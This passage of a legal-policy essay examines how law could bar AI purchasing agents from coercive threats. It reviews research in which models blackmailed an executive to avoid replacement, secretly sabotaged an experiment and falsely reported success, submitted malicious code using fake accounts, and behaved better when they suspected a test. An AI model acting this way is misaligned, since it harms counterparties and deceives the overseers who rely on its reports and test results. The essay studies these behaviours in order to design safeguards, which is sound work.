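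Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, relied on the moral baseline and drew heavily on American case law. For him, a proposal is coercive if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in and refusing would leave it worse off than it ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate its rights. By this test, (a) isn't coercive, but (b) is when the supplier badly needs the money. Message (c) is harder to classify. The supplier has no right to hide its faulty labels, so a report to the regulator wouldn't leave it worse off than it ought to be. But a court would probably call the agent's demand blackmail.

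According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. A judge deciding one dispute can choose a baseline to suit it, but a regulator who has to grade thousands of simulated negotiations needs the baseline chosen beforehand.

### A test based on cost

A statute could also consider the sender's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Grant Lamond, a legal philosopher, who thinks the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something *because* the recipient doesn't want it. As a rough test, a threat is suspect if carrying it out would harm the recipient and cost the sender more money than it would bring in. The sender would then have no reason to mention the act except to apply pressure. This is close to Elhauge's idea of a contrived threat,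 but it requires comparing two amounts of money rather than working out what somebody would have done.

The test works well for message (d). Publishing the email would gain the retailer nothing and cost a little staff time. Other examples go less well. Each of the acts in the table would harm the recipient:

| Threatened act | Gain (*G*) | Cost (*C*) | Test | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the supplier's private email | 0 | 1 | Suspect | Criminal |
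| Sue over a genuine debt of 20 | 20 | 30 | Suspect | Lawful |
| Sell a secret to a newspaper unless the target pays 50 | 10 | 0 | Cleared | Criminal |
| Switch to a rival that charges 95 instead of 100 | 5 | 0 | Cleared | Lawful |
| Switch to a rival that charges 104 instead of 100 | 0 | 4 | Suspect | Lawful |

It would be a mistake to class a creditor's threat to sue over a small debt as coercion. A creditor that must pay its own lawyers 30 to recover 20 would lose 10 by suing, so the threat makes sense mainly as pressure. But the debt is real, and many small debts would go unpaid if creditors could never threaten to sue over them.

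In the newspaper case, the test errs in the other direction and clears a blackmail threat. The blackmailer would rather have 50 from the target, but would still make 10 by selling the story. The test would also clear Autumn Jackson's actual demand for $40 million if a tabloid would have paid her anything worthwhile for her story.

The last row matters most for purchasing agents. Buyers often bluff by saying "we have other options" when those options are worse. The test catches this bluff but allows the same words from a buyer who has a cheaper offer from another seller. It would also catch many final offers, because whoever walks away from a deal that is still profitable gives up the profit.

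The test catches ordinary creditors if it ignores how suing affects their reputation, but counting reputation also helps professional blackmailers. If other customers will pay more promptly after seeing the creditor sue, and that is worth 15, the total gain is 35 against a cost of 30, so the threat passes the test. But if publishing one email makes a blackmailer's next target more likely to pay, and that is worth 5, the threat in the first row also passes.

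A drafter could exempt anyone with a genuine claim to what they demand, which would protect the creditor, and could treat threats to reveal private secrets as suspect regardless of what a newspaper would pay for them. Both changes are sensible, but they bring back the judgements about rights and entitlements that the calculation was supposed to avoid.

### Three ways to write the ban

Consider three possible wordings for the conduct that a disposition mandate would limit:

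1. *The broad ban.* "An AI agent shall not threaten a counterparty."
2. *The extortion clause.* "An AI agent shall not do anything that would be extortion, as defined by law, if a human did it intending the natural effect of the words."
3. *The cost test.* "An AI agent shall not say that it or its principal will harm a counterparty unless the counterparty complies, if doing so would cost the principal more than it gained."

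The extortion clause needs its closing comparison with a human because an AI agent has no intent that the law recognises. That comparison comes from California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

| If the supplier refuses, the retailer will | Broad ban | Extortion clause | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) buy elsewhere | Forbidden, on an ordinary reading | Allowed | Depends on the rival's price |
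| (b) withhold money it owes | Forbidden | Arguable | Usually allowed |
| (c) report a real labelling breach | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Usually forbidden |
| (d) publish a private email | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the email is worth selling |

The broad ban is the easiest to apply but the least effective. People speak of threatening to take their business elsewhere, so an ordinary reader would count (a) as a threat. The retailer's agent could still leave without warning, and the supplier would lose the customer without a chance to match the rival's price. More likely, the developer would train the model to write "we would be delighted to renew at 15% less", which puts the same pressure on the supplier but is phrased as an offer.

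The cost test gives its strangest result for (b). A retailer that withholds 100 keeps 100, minus its expected loss if the supplier sues. If the supplier can't afford to sue, that loss is close to zero and the threat passes. The test therefore most readily allows threats against the weakest suppliers. The result for (c) depends on whether the retailer could itself be liable for selling mislabelled goods, which has little to do with coercion. Reporting the labels normally takes the retailer time and disrupts its supply, but if it could be liable, reporting might leave it better off, and the same message would be allowed.

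The extortion clause fits existing law best and doesn't prohibit (a), but it is as unclear as existing law on (b) and (c). Drafters could extend it to any message that would let the supplier cancel the contract for duress, which would cover (b) much better. The agent would then have to judge whether the supplier had a reasonable alternative, which depends on the supplier's bank balance and other customers, and the agent usually can't see these.

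### Reviews, deadlines and threats without words

Suppose a traveller's agent tells a hotel that it will post an honest one-star review unless the hotel refunds a night without heating. The refund is connected to the complaint, so under the reasoning in *Jackson* this is probably lawful. If the agent demanded a free weekend next summer instead, the connection would be much weaker. The broad ban forbids both messages. The cost test does too, because writing a review takes effort and earns the traveller nothing. Public reviews depend on people who write them for no reward, so a test that treats unrewarded acts as suspicious is a poor guide here.

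An agent that writes "this price ends at five o'clock" when it would accept the same price tomorrow is lying about the baseline. The counterparty has no right to the price tomorrow, so the statement isn't extortion, and most people would call it deceptive rather than threatening. The cost test might forbid it, because ending a profitable offer costs the seller money, but it would forbid a genuine deadline for the same reason. A rule against false statements would address the lie more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans some false deadlines aimed at consumers.

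If the supplier also uses an agent, the threat may not frighten anyone. The Hobbs Act requires a victim who hands over property out of fear, but if a program accepts the discount automatically, its human owner may not learn of the threat until the invoices arrive. The extortion clause would have to require courts to treat the exchange as if there were a human on each side.

Two agents that deal with each other every day can also threaten without words. The retailer's agent might cut its next order by a fifth whenever the supplier refuses a discount and restore it when the supplier gives in, and the supplier's agent would soon learn the pattern. Nozick's definition of coercion requires the coercer to communicate a claim, and all three drafts would be hard to apply without a message. A statute could count patterns of retaliation as threats, but a buyer who orders less when the price is high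 behaves much the same way.

### Should the rule also cover giving in?

Legislators might also consider the agent that receives the threat, since a threat would have little point if suppliers' agents never gave in. Let *p* be the chance that the recipient gives in, *D* the value of the discount and *C* the net cost of carrying out the threat. If the sender always carries out its threat when refused, making one is worthwhile when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. With a discount worth 15 and a cost of 1, the threat is worthwhile unless at least 15 in 16 recipients refuse. A sender that only bluffs needs even fewer recipients to give in, because it never bears the cost of carrying out the threat.

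A duty to refuse would therefore work only if almost everyone obeyed it, and the first suppliers to obey would bear the losses needed to protect everyone else. Duress law treats the person who gives in as a victim, but a statute that forbade the supplier's agent to concede could make a small firm lose its business over a 15% discount its owner would rather have accepted.

The agent would also need to identify which demands to resist. If a creditor writes "Pay the invoice or we will sue" and the invoice is correct, the agent should pay. An agent that refused everything resembling a threat would leave valid debts unpaid. A lighter rule would bar the agent from conceding on its own and require it to pass the message to its principal, who would then learn of the threat in time to call a lawyer or the police.

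A rule about the sender's dispositions should count a threat whether or not it works, because a model's rate of threats shouldn't depend on how stubborn the simulated suppliers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers follow Nozick in saying that a person has been coerced only if they comply. New York's coercion offence also requires compliance, while section 875(d) punishes sending the threat.

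### Rules, standards and training

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards. Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to follow and enforce. Kaplow concluded that a rule is more likely to be worth the effort when the same kind of conduct happens often.

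That favours rules for AI agents, which may send millions of similar messages. Training is another reason to prefer rules. To teach a model which messages are wrongful, a developer has to label examples as acceptable or not, and it can't take those labels from a standard that a court won't interpret for another three years. Suppose the developer prepares 10,000 negotiations that each include a message like (c), and the reviewing lawyers reject the message in 6,000 of them and accept it in 4,000, for no consistent reason. Training would then discourage the offer of silence in some cases and encourage it in others that look the same.

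*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that vague language is riskier in training than in law. Courts publish decisions, follow precedents and correct each other on appeal, and American judges can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to guide anyone. A model that applies a vague principle during training has no comparable system to correct it. The paper accepts, however, that broad standards can adapt better to an uncertain future.

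A developer facing a vague standard could train its model to stay well away from the boundary, as a careful driver does with "unreasonable speed". How much usefulness the model loses depends on what is near the boundary. Hardly anyone needs an agent that trades silence about faulty labels for a discount, so a model could avoid everything like (c) and lose little, but one that also avoided everything like (a) would be nearly useless to a buyer. A vague standard is therefore more tolerable for threats about secrets and accusations than for threats about future business.

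Legislators could instead write a list, much as New York's coercion law does. For example, they could forbid an agent to seek a better price by saying or implying that it or its principal will:

- publish private information;
- report an offence or breach, unless the demand is for compensation for that same breach;
- withhold money that the principal's own records show to be due.

This list allows (a) and forbids (b), (c) and (d). It relies mostly on facts that the retailer's agent can check, although somebody could falsify the records. Its weakness is that it leaves out other conduct, such as false reviews or a threat to cut off a dependent rival's stock, like the one in the vending-machine tests. Legislators would have to keep adding entries, and agents are likely to find new kinds of pressure faster than legislators can add them.

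### Can models interpret the law themselves?

One reply is that older software needed exact rules, whereas a language model can read statutes and cases and apply a phrase like "wrongful use of fear" to a new situation. Boeglin describes statutes and case law as sources that machines can learn from, and wants the law to coach AI systems as well as penalise them. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that legal prohibitions tend to be much clearer than moral ones, and that the law has established ways to settle disputes about its meaning. If so, legislators could use the extortion clause and leave the details to the model.

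He and colleagues tested how consistently models apply rules written in ordinary language. They adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%.

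These numbers sound worse than they are. A case counts as disagreement if even one of the five models answers differently, so if the models erred independently, each would need to depart from the usual answer only about 13% of the time to produce disagreement in half the cases. The models were also fairly small, freely downloadable, and well behind today's best. And the law of extortion, despite its problems, is more definite than a desire to benefit humanity.

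The experiment also found that the models generally read rules broadly. The researchers give the example of GPT-4, which they asked to operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. When they told it about a deadly virus and a lockdown, it shut a couple in the lift to keep them from harm. A model with a similar tendency might read "threaten" to include message (a) and become useless at bargaining, or it might read "protect the customer" as a reason to pressure the supplier over its labels.

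One of two remedies that reduced the disagreement was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the choices designers of law-abiding systems must make, and a regulator could make that choice for them. But the instructions helped much more with some rules than with others.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. He et al. gave one model twelve instructions for interpreting rules and measured how much the readings disagreed, from 0 when all twelve agree to 1 when they split evenly. A duty to "respect" people's privacy, reputation and property scored 0.345 on average. After the researchers' system changed "respect" to "not infringe upon", the score fell to 0.096. Changing a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty into a duty not to "promote or condone" them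 lowered the score from 0.265 to 0.027.

Both changes replace a duty to do something with a duty to refrain. This is encouraging for a ban on threats, which is already a duty to refrain. But the torture rule also became weaker, because a response that ignores torture altogether now complies. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues concede that interpreters may agree on a rule without having understood what its drafters wanted.

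Studies of AI legal reasoning give mixed results. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment first run on 31 US federal judges, involving a simulated war crimes appeal. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. In a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another test, about which jurisdiction's law applies to a case. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models were consistent and made none.

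That is encouraging for the extortion clause wherever the law is settled. Posner compared the models to law students and saw their rigid rule-following as a possible weakness. In a purchasing agent it may be more of a strength, since a model that ignores how likeable its principal is should be harder to talk into blackmail.

Models did badly in other tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners, which is a reason for regulators to be wary of using one model to judge another's threats. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models gave different answers about the ordinary meaning of legal language when the researchers varied the question.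 Their answers matched people's judgements only moderately, though larger models did better.

All of these experiments used older models, and none was about extortion, so they can't show how well a current model would apply the clause. Newer models probably avoid many of the plain mistakes, but they can't settle questions that the law has left open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer. If lawyers reasonably disagree about (c), a model that gives the same answer every time applies one side's reading, so whoever trained it has in effect decided what the law is.

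*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a related objection to using models in court, arguing that interpreting law legitimately takes more than producing the right kind of words. The objection is weaker for a purchasing agent than for a judge, because the agent only has to decide what to write, as a human buyer does, and a court can still overrule it. The objection is much stronger for a regulator that blocks a model's release because another model has classified its messages as extortionate.

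### Harrington's ban on pricing algorithms

Competition lawyers have considered a similar mandate for software that sets prices. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but lets each watch the others and keep its own prices high. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two shops that separately install programs that learn to set profitable prices. The programs come to keep prices high and punish each other for cutting them. Neither manager intended this or knew about the other's program. Harrington concludes that the shops have probably broken no law, because they never made an agreement.

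He proposes to ban pricing algorithms that use a scheme of rewards and punishments, whatever the managers intended. Under such a scheme, a firm keeps its price high while its rival does the same and cuts it if the rival undercuts. Courts can't observe whether a manager is following such a scheme, so they look for evidence that the firms communicated. But investigators can read a program's code. If the code is too complicated to understand, they can test the program in different situations and see what prices it sets.

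The idea transfers to coercion quite well in one respect. Harrington suggests changing only the rival's prices, across a representative sample of costs and demand, to see how the program responds. A tester could likewise change only whether the retailer in a negotiation owes the supplier money. An agent that threatens to withhold payment in both versions is ignoring the fact that makes the threat wrongful.

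Harrington also compares definitions by dividing the probability that the ban catches a collusive algorithm by the probability that it catches a competitive one; a better definition gives a higher ratio. Suppose a draft ban on threats catches 90% of coercive messages and 10% of lawful ones, a ratio of 9. If 10 of every 1,000 tough messages are coercive, the draft catches 9 of those and 99 lawful ones, so 11 of every 12 messages it catches are lawful. The ban would mostly restrain ordinary bargaining unless its definition were far more precise.

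To find suitable definitions, Harrington would simulate markets, look for properties that algorithms have when prices rise above the competitive level and lack otherwise, and then rerun the simulations with those properties banned. A researcher who designs a simulated market can calculate its competitive price, but no comparable figure exists for how much pressure a buyer may put on a supplier. People would therefore first have to label the coercive negotiations by hand, using one of the disputed baselines.

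Harrington's proposal also optimistically assumes that the useful features of pricing software, such as estimating demand and adjusting quickly to new conditions, are separate from the features that support collusion. They seem to be, but he admits that if they were the same, a ban would either do nothing or discourage competition. In bargaining, the useful and harmful features overlap much more. Leaving a supplier that won't lower its price punishes it, and the prospect of being dropped keeps prices down. A general ban on rewarding and punishing counterparties would therefore forbid leaving the supplier too. A narrower ban on particular punishments, such as publishing secrets, avoids this problem.

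Some critics think no new kind of ban is necessary. Harrington quotes lawyers who argue that software is always the product of its programmers, who can make it comply with antitrust law. He replies that compliance would only stop the programs from communicating in ways that are illegal for humans, so they could still collude through their prices. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, challenges Harrington's starting point more directly, arguing that existing law can reach this kind of collusion. Courts tolerate silent coordination between humans because they can't find a rule that would forbid it without too many errors, and Sethi thinks the assumptions behind that tolerance don't hold for algorithms.

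Harrington also conceded that nobody had yet found such collusion in a real market. Coercive messages are less speculative, because models have already produced them in simulations. Existing laws also cover many of them. Instead of a mandate, courts could judge an agent's words by Ayres and Balkin's objective standards. A judge could hold the retailer liable for message (d) without much difficulty, but would still have to decide whether a 15% discount is a wrongful price for silence about a faulty label.

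## Whether a disposition can be trained and checked well enough to require it by law

Message (d), the threat to publish a private email, is blackmail under almost any definition, so legislators could begin with a mandate against threats like it before addressing harder cases. AI developers have also studied this kind of threat closely. Their experiments show that training can make blackmail much rarer, but also that a model can do well on a blackmail test without becoming much safer in general.

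### The 2025 blackmail study

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to replace Alex with a system that had different goals.

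To close off alternatives to blackmail, the researchers included emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

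These percentages don't predict how often a purchasing agent would blackmail a supplier, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke blackmail, and an agent looking for a discount can nearly always try something else. The study better shows how little written instructions help, since telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%.

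### Training models not to blackmail

Those models are now old, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train the behaviour out of their successors. The paper traces the problem mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it reverted to patterns from the text it had first learned to predict, probably including science fiction about dangerous machines.

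The first experiments tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame a person for a crime when given the opportunity. Averaged across the three tests, it did so in 22% of runs. The researchers began by generating thousands of similar scenarios and training the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had not taken the opportunity. The rate fell only to 15%.

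They then changed the responses but kept the same kind of scenario. They generated the new responses with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within society's rules, and deleted it before training. In these, the model tended to discuss the ethics of its situation, where before it had often just passed over the bad option. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

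A different dataset placed the temptation in somebody else's life. A user described a dilemma in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model gave careful advice. This matched the best earlier result with a small fraction of the training text, which developers measure in tokens, or fragments of words:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
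|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model resists | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

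Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though they weren't written about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

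Telling the model to "stop at nothing" made it behave worse. But when the researchers put that instruction before well-behaved responses during training, the misbehaviour rate fell further than it would have without the instruction. Developers may therefore be able to train a retailer's purchasing agent to keep some restraint even when the retailer tells it to be ruthless, though these experiments did not involve price negotiation.

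Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. A developer can evidently remove this behaviour in a known scenario.

### What a pass mark would reward

A blackmail rate of zero is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere if the model was trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained this way. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was trained on broader material.

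The experimental models showed the same pattern. Kutasov and colleagues checked them with an automated audit that played no part in their training. Training on scenarios like the blackmail test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on the audit, whereas the model trained on advice did better on both. The researchers consider training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

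For legislators, how a model behaves outside a test matters more than a score of zero threats on it. Suppose the law allows at most 1 extortionate threat in 10,000 test negotiations. One developer trains its model on thousands of imitations of the test. Another uses varied examples to teach its model why threats are wrong. Both models pass and the law treats them alike, even though the first is more likely to threaten a supplier in a situation the test doesn't cover.

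The better method can work with much less data. The advice dataset was about 28 times smaller than the test-like dataset whose results it matched, so a developer that knows how to build one has little reason to imitate the test. But Anthropic found this method only after trying many others, and it was trying to solve a broad problem. A company with a release date and a published test would have much less reason to look for improvements that the test doesn't measure.

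A test that counted only blackmail would also miss similar misconduct. In one run of the 2025 study, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat but told Johnson's wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automated company alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash emailed the whole company about it. Neither email contained a demand, so neither would count as blackmail.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures and found four kinds, which they report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at Google DeepMind that had objected to an experiment. It secretly replaced a key file with zeros, let the experiment run, and reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did so in a total of 200 runs, although most sometimes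 interfered without permission and told the team.

In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors and removed a $35,000 payment to him from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to falsify the board's minutes. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they tailored the scenarios to the models they were testing at the time. The results mainly give legislators reason not to treat a good blackmail score as evidence of good conduct in general.

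### Threats in negotiations between agents

In the blackmail study, an AI threatened a human to avoid being replaced. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the purchasing agent's work, in which two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one agent to get its preferred slot by coercion and gave it tools to penalize the other.

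The coercing agent got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% ended with no meeting, often because the agent rejected a compromise. Agents told to deceive got their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and far fewer of their runs ended without a meeting. A mandate that covered only threats would therefore leave agents free to use deception, the more effective method, unless other rules prohibited it.

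Models differed widely in how often they made threats. In three other settings, where an agent sought a reviewing agent's approval for a flawed proposal, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in nearly every run. Across all four settings, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240, despite instructions to coerce. Differences this large between advanced models are good evidence that a developer's choices affect the disposition.

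The low Claude figures partly reflect the mix of tasks, because all 21 threats came in the scheduling negotiations. If Opus 4.6 ran the roughly 300 negotiations the design called for, its threat rate in them was nearly 6%, compared with less than 1% overall. An official test that mixed bargaining with other tasks could make a model look much less coercive than it is when negotiating. The two Claude models also used a punitive tool in about a quarter of their runs, almost always to record a code review as a reason to block a software release. Smith and colleagues consider that ambiguous at most, but a regulator would have to decide whether to count it as coercion.

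A mandate might also require a more specific disposition than not making threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to train a particular response to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. Bob could make his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if the rival carries out the threat.

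For this to work, the agent must respond to the harmless threat in the same way as the ordinary one. The researchers compared its responses to the two in 101 scenarios. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better, and about equally well. One was fine-tuning (further training), tested on GPT-3.5, an old model. The other used three separate prompts to detect the harmless threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to that.

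The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and simple prompting sometimes changed unrelated behaviour considerably. If regulators enforcing a disposition mandate tested only the model's unprocessed output, as China's standard does, a developer would get no credit for the method that worked best, because much of it is in the software around the model.

### Models that suspect a test

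A test is a poor guide to real negotiations if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently. In the 2025 study, Anthropic prompted Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed Johnson 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. These statements may not reflect what drove its behaviour. If they did, a regulator that saw only the runs Opus 4 identified as tests would have underestimated how often it blackmails in situations it believes are real by a factor of about eight.

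This also weakens the first of the zeros. In the document published with Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail tests and two similar ones. The model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent real situations.

Some newer models also often write that they might be in a test. In the simulation where Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment, Lynch and colleagues found that it wrote this in 12 of 20 runs, while models from other developers did so in at most 2 of 20. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion affected its behavior.

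Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, using tools that examine the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

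It can make behaviour worse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, with its usual cyber safeguards turned off, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

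Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes nothing is real. A regulator would need the same rule, or developers could excuse any failed test by arguing that the model thought the situation wasn't real.

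Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. If two expert organisations can't settle that after an incident involving them both, a regulator applying a pass mark to test results probably couldn't either.

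Car regulators have had a similar problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so prosecutors could charge people. A language model, however, can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending it.

### How much 3,000 clean tests prove

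Even a model that can't recognise a test might pass by luck. If its true rate of threats is *p* per negotiation, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent negotiations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a test with no threats, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

| Tests without a threat | Highest plausible rate | Threats at that rate in a million negotiations |
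|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% | About 140,000 |
| 100 | About 3% | About 30,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |

A model that makes no threats in 3,000 tests could still make about 1,000 in a million negotiations. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times, which is enough to show that a failure recurs, but a model that passed all 20 runs could still fail about one time in seven. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need around 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible because simulated negotiations are fairly cheap.

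The pass rule can also misclassify models. If the law allows no threats in 3,000 tests, a model that makes threats in 1 of every 1,000 tests on average has a 5% chance of passing. A safer model, with a rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 26% chance of failing. Developers would want a second attempt, but unlimited attempts would let worse models pass by chance. A developer that submitted 20 slightly different versions of the worse model would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

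The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 document says that its test suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. Suppose a regulator runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and each scenario makes the model threaten someone either almost every time or almost never. The 3,000 runs then amount to little more than 30 observations. Even if no run contains a threat, 1 in 10 comparable scenarios could plausibly provoke one.

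The tests must also resemble the negotiations in which retailers will use the model. A model might never threaten anyone under neutral instructions but do so in 20% of negotiations when told to be ruthless. If 1% of retailers told it to be ruthless, the rest gave it neutral instructions, and all negotiated equally often, it would make threats in 2,000 of every million negotiations. A regulator that tested it only with neutral instructions would find no threats, however many tests it ran.

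Finally, the grader has to recognise threats in the transcripts. In a demonstration for the 2025 study, Claude Sonnet 3.6 sent Johnson an email hinting that it had information that could affect him personally, without mentioning the affair. If a grader misses one threat in five, finding none in 3,000 runs supports an upper limit of only 1.25 threats per 1,000 runs. If it misses nearly all veiled threats, the result is very little evidence of how often they occur, and a developer might unknowingly train its model to hint instead of threatening openly.

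### What a regulator could check instead

Tests can still be useful if developers can't prepare for them. A regulator could publish one set of test negotiations and keep another secret. If a model makes no threats in 3,000 published negotiations but makes 60 in 3,000 secret ones of similar difficulty, the developer has probably trained it on the published set, and the regulator should rely on the secret result.

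The secret scenarios would need to be replaced regularly, since news of them would spread. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training took place before the blackmail study was published. Scenarios should also resemble ordinary work as closely as possible. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployments to make tests harder for models to recognise. A regulator could go further and replay real negotiations, with the names changed, up to the point where the supplier refuses.

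Training records would help a regulator interpret the scores. The law could require developers to disclose what data they used to discourage threats, how closely it resembled the official test, and whether it improved results on tests kept out of training. For example, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, so a regulator who knew this would give its score of zero less weight than the same score from Opus 4.5.

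Such records are useful only to someone who can demand them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a regulator would need access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

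Incident data has the advantage of coming from real use. If a regulator read 3,000 negotiations chosen at random from a retailer's records and found no threats, the same arithmetic would apply as for simulated negotiations, and nobody would have to assume that the simulation resembled the retailer's business. But this check can only begin after release, so it couldn't protect the first suppliers a coercive model dealt with. It would also require access to confidential messages, usually held by the retailer or its software provider.

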